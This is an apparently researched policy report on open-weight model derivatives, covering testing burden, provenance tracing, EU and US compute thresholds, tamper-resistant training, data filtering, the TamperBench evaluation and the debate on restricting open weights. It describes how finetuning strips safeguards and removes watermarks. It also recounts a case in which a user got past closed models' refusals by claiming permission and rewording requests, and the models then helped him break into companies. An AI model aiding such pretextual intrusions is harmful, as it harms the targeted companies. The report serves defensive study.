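Groups can also combine models after training. Suppose one group finetunes a base model to work in a minority language and another finetunes the same base model to summarise legal documents. Researchers have shown that two such changes can be merged into a model that does the task in that language. Neither group has to pay for both rounds of finetuning, or find legal summaries in the minority language to train on.

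Either method may increase the total cost while reducing each person's share. Chan and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Cheaper participation leads more people to build capable models, many for legitimate reasons.
2. Some of these models will be general enough, or will have taken enough computation, to need testing for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour.
3. Good testing is slow and expensive, and may need experts in several fields.
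4. It is hard to make a loose group of contributors pay for it, especially if they are anonymous.
5. More models will therefore go untested, and some of them may cause harm through misuse or through their own faults.

The argument holds only if testing remains difficult. Chan and colleagues accept that if someone could test all these models reliably, having more of them would not increase the danger. They also consider a dedicated testing organisation, but doubt it could keep up.

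Combining models makes the testing workload grow especially fast. A hundred adapters for one base model can form 4,950 pairs, and testing each adapter separately does not show what a pair will do. Nobody would build most of these pairs, though, and many would work badly.

Developments since 2023 support the argument about the number of models better than the argument about their abilities. Hosting sites carry thousands of models without safeguards and tens of thousands of deepfake variants, far more than anyone tests thoroughly. But the derivative with the most worrying new abilities, GLM-5.3, came from a well-funded company rather than volunteers who pooled their GPUs. Chan and colleagues called large-scale merging "highly speculative". A testing programme could reasonably skip most small derivatives if it had an easy way to pick out the few that matter. Chan and colleagues note that the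 burden depends on the level of ability or computation at which testing is required.

### Tracing a derivative to its base model

An investigator who finds a harmful derivative may want to know which model it came from, because that can show whether the derivative's maker broke a licence or which developer's safeguards failed. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of tool for tracing a derivative to its original model.

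A watermark is a hidden mark that the developer puts into the model before release. Some watermarks adjust how the software picks each word, but a user can switch off that software. A sturdier kind is built into the weights. The developer might train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights that only someone who knows the pattern can find. But Casper and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary modifications, such as finetuning, quantization, merging or removing some weights, made watermarks undetectable. QLoRA involves both quantization and finetuning, so someone using it might remove the mark without meaning to.

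Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other, and it needs no preparation by the developer. Models that different teams trained from scratch have unrelated weights, even if they behave alike, while finetuning usually leaves a derivative close to its base. LoRA makes the relationship easier to see because it leaves the weights outside the adapted matrices unchanged. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping a whole site takes far more because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. A site with 10,000 models has about 50 million pairs. Matching each upload against only a few hundred well-known base models requires far fewer comparisons.

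The method works poorly on models with more than one parent, such as those made by averaging the weights of several models. It also fails on distillation, where someone trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model inherits behaviour but no weights. Casper and colleagues point to recent work that compares models by their behaviour, which may eventually help. They add that tracing models whose origin has been deliberately disguised would require stronger methods than those available, and that any method will sometimes flag the wrong model.

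A proof of training is a cryptographic record that lets a developer show how it trained a model, for instance that it left out a particular set of harmful data. These proofs take too much computation for models with billions of weights. They also require the developer's cooperation, so an honest developer can use them to earn trust, but they cannot expose a developer who refuses to take part.

Adoption of tools for tracing models is also limited. None of the technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned them, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes their use as inconsistent. Even a perfect tool would identify the base model, not the person who changed it. The weight-based methods also require a copy of the modified model, which investigators will not have if its owner keeps it private and publishes only its outputs.

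### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

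The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. Its provider then has to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below that threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

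Under the Act, an existing model can be finetuned into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who does this takes on a provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make that person the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects how general, capable or risky the model is. The practical test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

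If a modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because a fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more strictly for doing the same thing. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so finetuning on the same data takes ten times the computation on a model ten times as large. Since the number of parameters usually stays the same, the test is in effect whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer. For the 65B LLaMA, which Meta trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 470 billion tokens, while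 the 9,000 conversations used for Guanaco contain perhaps 9 million tokens.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is also treated as posing systemic risk, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications may qualify at present and call the rule "primarily forward-looking". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

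Responsibility also depends on who does the finetuning. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pretraining as part of that model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue. When Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, it remained responsible for the result regardless of how much computation it used. An outsider who did the same training would become the provider only if the work passed the one-third test or otherwise changed the model significantly.

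With hosted finetuning, it can be unclear whether the company or the customer made the change. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. This factor points towards the company if it never releases the weights, but the answer is less clear if customers can download them.

These duties apply only to models supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for them. They don't cover a person who finetunes a model at home for private use, however much computation the run takes.

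Under the one-third rule, the Commission says that large modifications need a new responsible party because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they will change the model's systemic risk. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of small ones, including the cheap removal of refusals. If so, a provider whose model poses systemic risk would have to test how it behaves after tampering, which few developers report doing.

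Computation was one of several possible tests. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's own research service, considers measuring how far a modification has changed a model's abilities or its answers to individual questions, as well as indirect signs such as computation and the amount of data. Direct measurement would fit the problem better, since a model that has stopped refusing would give visibly different answers. But someone would have to test every derivative, whereas a finetuner can estimate computation with one multiplication.

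### Enforcement in the EU so far

The European Commission's guidelines set out how it intends to enforce the EU's AI Act, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

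The office can even require a provider to withdraw a model, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Withdrawal ends access to a closed model but stops only the official downloads of an open-weight one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, a transparency law for the largest models, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training and any later finetuning by the developer. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether a modification is large enough to require new disclosures.

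These provisions cover derivatives that the developer makes itself, but not those made by an outsider with one GPU. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computation to train a model, and downloading a model that someone else trained does not meet that test. The original developer still has to publish its report when it releases weights, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

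New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered one type of derivative, models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. It would have applied to a company that did large-scale copying of a leading model's abilities, but not to a hobbyist. Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53, which also focuses on the companies that train the largest models.

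SB 1047 would have gone further. It defined a covered model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, and assigned responsibility for derivatives based on the size of the modification. If someone used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to finetune a covered model, the result became a new covered model and the finetuner became its developer. Below either threshold, the finetuned model remained a derivative of the original.

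The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor those derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care, as far as possible, that people could trace a derivative's harmful actions back to that derivative, which would have required better provenance tools than now exist. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down the copies of their models under their own control, but not downloaded copies, which they have no way to shut down.

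Under SB 1047, a company that failed to take reasonable care before releasing a model could have been responsible for harm from a version that a stranger finetuned at home. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's guidelines on modified models states such a duty as directly.

### Could a compute threshold catch a home finetuning run?

Take a run that finetunes a 65B model on 10 million tokens, about the size of Guanaco's training set. A common rule estimates training computation as:

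operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight and token. The backward pass accounts for four, half of them to pass the error back through the layers and half to calculate the weights' gradients. QLoRA skips nearly all the gradients for the frozen weights, which brings the figure down to about four. Gradient checkpointing repeats the forward pass and can bring it back up to about six. Using six therefore gives a fair upper estimate:

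6 × 65,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

The table compares this run with the legal thresholds.

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 26,000 |
| EU, a third of the 65B LLaMA's original training | 1.8 × 10²³ | 47,000 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2.6 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), finetuned model counts as new | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 million |
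| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 26 million |

At the speed of the GPUs Meta used to pretrain LLaMA, one card would finish the example run in about seven hours. It would need about 39 years to do a third of the computation in LLaMA's original training, and about 2,100 years to do 10²⁵ operations.

A lawmaker could set a lower threshold, but not low enough to be useful. The example run takes as much computation as pretraining a tiny model of 100 million parameters on 6.5 billion tokens, which a student with a gaming computer could do. A threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover a huge number of harmless projects, and enforcing it would mean monitoring privately owned computers. The threshold would still miss the shortest runs, since finetuning a 7B model on ten examples takes thousands of times less computation.

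Counting the base model's computation toward a derivative's total does not help much either. Every derivative of a model above 10²⁵ operations would then exceed the threshold, including the harmless ones. The law would still need another way to decide which of their makers should have duties, and the Commission uses the one-third test for this.

Computation measures how much work a training run involved, not what it changed. Teaching a model a minority language may take far more computation than removing its refusals. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

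Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds were meant to cover base models. The Commission's guidelines note that large training runs require planning and computing power allocated in advance, so a company can tell before it starts whether it will exceed the threshold. There are few such companies, and they can afford to test their models. Checking one base model before release is far easier than checking thousands of derivatives afterwards. People who finetune still depend mostly on the base model for broad gains in ability, so base models are a sensible place to start.

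The reply is convincing only if the thresholds cover the base models that matter, and the strongest open ones may fall below them. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count towards the computation. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which uses 104 billion, would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's 10²⁶, more than a hundred times what Meta used for LLaMA. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so these models may be closer to the thresholds than pretraining alone would suggest. The European Commission can designate a highly capable model that falls below 10²⁵, but SB 53 gives California's regulators no similar power.

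Lawmakers can also regulate what a model does or what people use it for. The AI Act already does this for AI systems, the finished products that people build around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that someone who adapts a low-risk system for a high-risk purpose can trigger new duties, however little computation the adaptation takes. But amendments to the act have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, and national authorities will do much of the enforcement. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be.

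Under the same amendments, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026. The ban is directly relevant to the deepfake models described earlier, and it can apply to a small adapter trained on a gaming card as well as to a large company's product. To enforce it, the authorities still have to find the adapter and the person who made or supplied it.

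## Can a model be released so that harmful finetuning fails?

Nobody has shown how to publish a model's weights so that harmful finetuning reliably fails. The most promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Models built this way withstood 10,000 steps of finetuning in their developers' own tests, but the method limits only a model's knowledge, not its tendency to comply with harmful requests. In 2026, another team got harmful answers from all 21 open-weight models it tested while lowering their exam scores by no more than a tenth.

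### Training that anticipates tampering

Ordinary safety training is fragile largely because it changes little beyond the first words of a reply. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) suggested that developers prepare a model for tampering before releasing it. The developer trains the model to be a poor starting point for finetuning on one chosen harmful task and a normal starting point for everything else. The aim is to make the harmful finetuning require so many extra examples or training steps (updates of the weights) that an attacker would rather build a model from scratch.

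In a small experiment, they tried to stop an early type of language model from learning to identify people's gender while leaving it able to identify their professions, and they largely succeeded. Training the model to do badly at the blocked task made little difference alone. The developer also had to simulate an attacker's finetuning during training.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the same idea to modern chatbots. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a cycle:

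1. Finetune a copy of the model for several steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave a safer copy, while penalising any loss of ordinary ability.

In other words, training looks for the weights that minimise this sum:

a × (harm after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

The numbers a and b set the balance between the two goals. Without the second term, the developer could overwrite the model with noise, which would prevent misuse but also make the model useless.

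How the team measured harm mattered a great deal. They first rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, but it learned to disrupt only the first few training steps, and the simulated attacker quickly recovered. They then rewarded it for keeping its predictions of the dangerous answers as uncertain as possible, and this worked throughout the simulated attack.

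Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including some added because those attacks had broken earlier versions, and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of finetuning. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, reasoning that someone able to spend a large share of the original pretraining cost could build an unprotected model anyway. But 500 steps of finetuning costs far less than that, and many attackers could afford something in between.

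### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject while leaving its other knowledge intact. In one version, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to process dangerous texts differently, so that its internal activity no longer carries the information. The training also keeps the model's internal activity on harmless texts as it was.

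Harmful knowledge usually survives attempts to remove it from a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied circuit breaking to a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the protection soon stopped working when they finetuned the model on ordinary text unrelated to biological threats. That text could not have taught the model the answers, so circuit breaking must have hidden the knowledge without erasing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about unlearning in general, and notes that as few as ten unrelated examples have broken leading methods.

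O'Brien and colleagues tried to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with false beliefs. They had another model rewrite scientific papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last phase of pretraining. This made little difference, and finetuning on the false papers often raised the model's scores on questions about biological threats. The team suspects that texts in the style of biology helped the model guess well on multiple-choice tests. Casper and colleagues add that changing one belief can have unwanted effects on related ones.

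### Filtering the pretraining data

If knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer can try to make sure that the model never acquires it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without texts related to biological threats. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words from a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of documents contain too few of them to need a second look.
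2. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. For most of the pretraining data, the team skipped this stage and dropped every flagged document. This removed 8.4% of the total, including many harmless texts. They used the second stage only for some models, in a shorter final phase of training.

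The team tested the models' knowledge with biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

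They then finetuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, using both full finetuning and LoRA. The models substantially resisted this finetuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as defences added after pretraining had withstood. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
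| Finetuning on unrelated text | holds | soon fails |
| Finetuning on dangerous subjects, up to 10,000 steps | largely holds | fails much earlier |
| Question comes with a text containing the answer | fails | holds |
| Finetuning and a text containing the answer | fails | fails |

The third row shows a basic limit of filtering. A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search tool could look up the information without a model, so the added danger may be small. But human experts are better than beginners at finding technical information, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a model without this knowledge would also be a worse research assistant. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

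Filtering has failed in at least one larger model, gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective when they finetuned the model to estimate its worst-case risks. The difference between the two results is hard to explain because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed or how much computation they used to filter it. The details of the filter may matter, and a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents the filter misses.

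Filtering seems to work best for a whole field of precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. It works poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with crime, which require no special knowledge. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, possibly because a model needs to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. Filtering therefore does little to protect a model's refusals from finetuning. In cybersecurity, the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether a filter can separate the two.

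Only a developer who is pretraining a model can use this defence, so it cannot protect models already in circulation. The developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive run. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that were weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots, so the results may not carry over to the leading open models.

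### Testing other people's defences

Developers of defences choose their own attacks and metrics, which makes their claims hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. The attacks included finetuning on harmless or harmful data and changing a model's internal activity while it runs.

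A finetuning run has many settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and a defence that holds at one setting may fail at another. Attackers can try again with different settings, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. The team therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, about 7,500 runs in total, and reported the worst result.

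They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They also ignored any run that cut the model's score on a general exam by more than 10%. Without this limit, the search would favour models that comply with every request but can no longer do much. In one case, unrestricted tampering reduced a model's exam score from 59% to 18%.

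Even with the limit, every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74. Undefended 7B and 8B models scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The table shows the original Llama 3 8B chatbot and two of the defended versions. CRL is a later form of circuit breaking.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Worst-case harmfulness | Exam score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
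| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR gave the largest reduction, but the model had lost more than half of its exam score before anyone attacked it. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose such a model over the original, which anyone can still download.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences themselves, on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. In a preliminary test, a larger model was no more resistant. The 70B version of Llama 3 reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after finetuning on only 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

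Independent testers have generally found less resistance than developers claim. Casper and colleagues write that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while tests by other teams found that the best methods resisted only several hundred steps. Part of this gap comes from the units, because one step usually processes a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, the batch size used in *Deep Ignorance*, 500 steps would use 8,000 examples. Hossain and colleagues cite the same survey but give the developers' claims in steps, which makes the gap look wider. But the units cannot explain why defences that had passed their developers' tests failed in TamperBench. Several of those developers had planned for weaker attacks, and searching over attack settings finds weaknesses that a few fixed attacks miss.

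TamperBench did not test data filtering, so the 10,000-step figure still comes from the people who built the filtered models. Other approaches are less developed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions research on safety limits that can be verified mathematically, but nobody has demonstrated them in a leading model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, urges developers to build safeguards into open-weight models but describes the available methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

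### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay tampering by releasing a model in stages. It first offers the model to a small group or through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing alarming happens. Until then, it can still change the safeguards or cancel the release.

Hosted finetuning can serve as one of these stages. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing an open release should allow harmful training data, which a company selling hosted finetuning would normally want to block. The developer would then see what people might do with the weights while it could still shut down the finetuned models.

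A developer could also release only part of a model, publishing most of the layers and keeping the rest on its server, so that nobody can run the model without the server. The user's computer would then have to contact the server for every token, which is slow, and someone might reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could instead publish the weights in encrypted form, but practical methods only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the 65B LLaMA.

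The best-known recent example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had grown more than its developers intended. During the delay, selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights.

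Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training are part of the weights, and Fasano and colleagues usually got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

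The delay was more useful for giving defenders a head start. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and its partners could look for other flaws before attackers had the same tool. But two weeks is a short time for that work, and it was too short for outside evaluation to inform the decision, since CAISI's assessment appeared almost three weeks after the weights came out.

### How much cost is enough?

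Casper and colleagues accept that enough finetuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. In their view, a practical defence can only make harmful finetuning "sufficiently onerous". Since an attacker will take the cheapest route available, the protection that a defence provides is limited by the smallest of three costs:

- undoing the defence
- switching to another model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards
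- building a model from scratch

Henderson and colleagues aimed to make finetuning a model for harm as expensive as training one from scratch. Training a leading model from scratch is enormously expensive, so in practice the cost of switching to an unprotected model usually limits how much a defence can deter misuse. They made a similar point about restricting access to models, which fails if even one equally capable model is freely available. A perfect defence on one company's model would therefore protect the public only until another company published an equally good model without it. Among the leading open models of 2026, that could take a month or two.

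The first cost is also low, at least in computing. The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, which would cost $170 even at $5 per GPU-hour. It used about one token for every 1,800 used in pretraining. The second stage of the filter took 0.83% of the training computation, roughly 15 times as much as the attack it withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Someone with the hardware and skill to run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money, and cheap finetuning has weakened this kind of barrier further.

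Training data may be a more serious obstacle. The researchers who compiled the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and questions for these tests reported spending more than $200,000 on them. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time on data. Data on real weapons would probably be harder to obtain than their harmless substitute. However, nobody has measured how good the data has to be, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether collecting it would hold attackers back much.

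This obstacle exists only where the model lacks knowledge, since removing refusals takes very little data. The cost per person also falls if people share the result. If one person spends $50,000 to undo a defence and 1,000 others download the modified model, the average cost is about $50. People already share models without refusals in large numbers. A group planning a biological attack would have more reason to keep its modified model secret, and would then pay the full cost.

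A defence that is too weak to stop an attacker can still help people who damage a model's safeguards by accident. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL did almost nothing against deliberate attacks, but after finetuning on harmless data the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with it and 0.35 without it. TamperBench also tested a much milder attack, with at most 64 steps and harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, which is close to the situation of a business that hasn't noticed a few bad examples in its training data. Another defence, Booster, reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 when its settings were tuned for this attack.

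## Should the release of open weights be restricted?

The dispute over restricting open weights is about the most capable models, whose built-in safeguards anyone can remove cheaply after downloading the weights. Few people in the debate want to ban open weights altogether. Supporters of restriction argue that a developer cannot undo a dangerous release. Opponents argue that restriction would concentrate power, and that no country can stop another country's developers from publishing. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, and China had drafted export controls that would exempt technology already made public.

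### The argument from irreversibility

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models. They proposed staged release or access for vetted users instead, which they thought could keep many of the benefits of openness. A developer can delay publishing weights but can't take them back afterwards, so there is a case for waiting if nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is.

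Cheap finetuning rules out the attractive compromise of publishing weights with built-in safeguards. None of the 21 open-weight models in the tests described in the previous section withstood tampering. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at "a few thousand dollars in compute". The developer of a highly capable model therefore has to choose between hosting it with safeguards and publishing it, in effect, without them.

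Delaying the release of open weights is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime. During the delay, researchers and small firms go without the model, and defenders go without a tool they could run privately. A policy of waiting also needs a rule for when to stop, since a developer can always find one more test to run.

### What the closed-model companies say

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August 2026, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. Researchers at Anthropic published a warning about GLM-5.3 in September. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacking software.

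Both companies also sell access to closed models and would probably gain customers if strong free competitors disappeared, which is a good reason to check their claims. Government testers in the US and Japan reached conclusions similar to Anthropic's about GLM-5.3's abilities. But those testers measured what the model can do, and high capability alone doesn't show that a ban on publishing such models would make anyone safer.

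Neither company has openly called for a ban. In July 2026, after the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined within days. Anthropic did not sign, although it says it opposes a ban. Masnick, a persistent critic of such restrictions, argues that Anthropic wants to prohibit everything that makes open models good. Defenders of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the GPUs on which people run and finetune these models, and publishes its own open models.

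The case for keeping models closed also depends on how well companies' safeguards work, and these can fail. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and continued.

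Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent, and that a locally run open model could now have done the same job. The case is strong evidence against relying on refusals, whether the model is open or closed, but weaker evidence against hosting. A hosting company can use registration to try to find out who users are and why they want the model, and it can still close an account if it learns of a crime.

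### Power and independence

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an influential early case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed full access to them. He also thought that nobody can make a general-purpose model, or a computer, impossible to misuse, so the law should deal with harmful uses.

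When a model's release is restricted, its developer still has it, and so do approved customers and perhaps a government. If the model is powerful enough to be dangerous in public hands, it also gives a large advantage to whoever holds it privately. Howard's argument about concentration of power is therefore strongest for the models that Seger and colleagues most want to restrict. It also weakens the argument for restricting models on the grounds that a release can't be undone, since a concentration of power may be just as hard to undo.

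Whether to restrict the release of open weights depends largely on how much power it spreads, since people who finetune still rely on a few companies for base models. A university or newspaper with a copy of the weights is more independent than one with only an account, but it still has far less power than the developer.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a similar argument about countries. Research he cites found public cloud regions (groups of data centres that anyone can rent) in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs. China and the United States had almost as many regions with GPUs (49) as the rest of the world combined (52). The US had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China about 15%. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so Gomes sees downloading and adapting one as one of the few ways they can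 build their own AI capacity.

Falling prices may not be enough to close this gap. Gomes reports that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but he points out that the steepest falls were in the cost of running finished models. A country that buys cheap answers from a foreign company still sends its data abroad and does not gain the ability to adapt a model to its own languages and laws.

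Restricting only the most capable models would preserve much of this benefit. Gomes's main example is smaller models that run on ordinary servers. Toh and Jain want tight control of leading models but would keep small ones freely downloadable for a similar reason. Gomes's argument is strongest against broad restrictions, or against a threshold that stays fixed while ordinary models improve past it.

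Open weights also let outsiders study a model without asking its developer. Researchers used them for much of the work on safety training and tampering that earlier sections described. Toh and Jain would replace this open access with special access for auditors and people who test models by attacking them. That could work well for planned audits, but it would be less helpful to a student with an unusual idea. Someone would also have to make sure that companies did not deny access to their critics.

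Supporters of open weights also point to security work. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in when closed models refused to help. Schemes that give registered defenders access to a less restricted model may reduce this problem, but a defender who needs one urgently may not have registered.

### Would restriction only move the problem?

The strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese, and Axios reported in August that Chinese laboratories were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases over security risks. A US limit on American developers would not have prevented the release of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks.

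The availability of similar foreign models reduces both the benefit and the harm of a national limit. If such a model is already available, or will be in a few months, neither criminals nor law-abiding users willing to use it lose much when an American company keeps its weights private. The limit still harms people who cannot or should not depend on a foreign model, and the American companies that lose users. The House chairmen's report is mainly about these harms. Supporters of restriction can also hope that one country's example helps bring about an agreement with others, but a limit that lasts for years without one would leave the market to foreign developers.

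Gomes goes further and argues that restriction could increase risk. If people lose a legal way to get capable models, he expects them to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western law, where oversight is weakest. He has two kinds of evidence:

- In December 2025 the US Department of Justice said that it had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia GPUs.
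- In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that their staff were using prohibited public AI tools.

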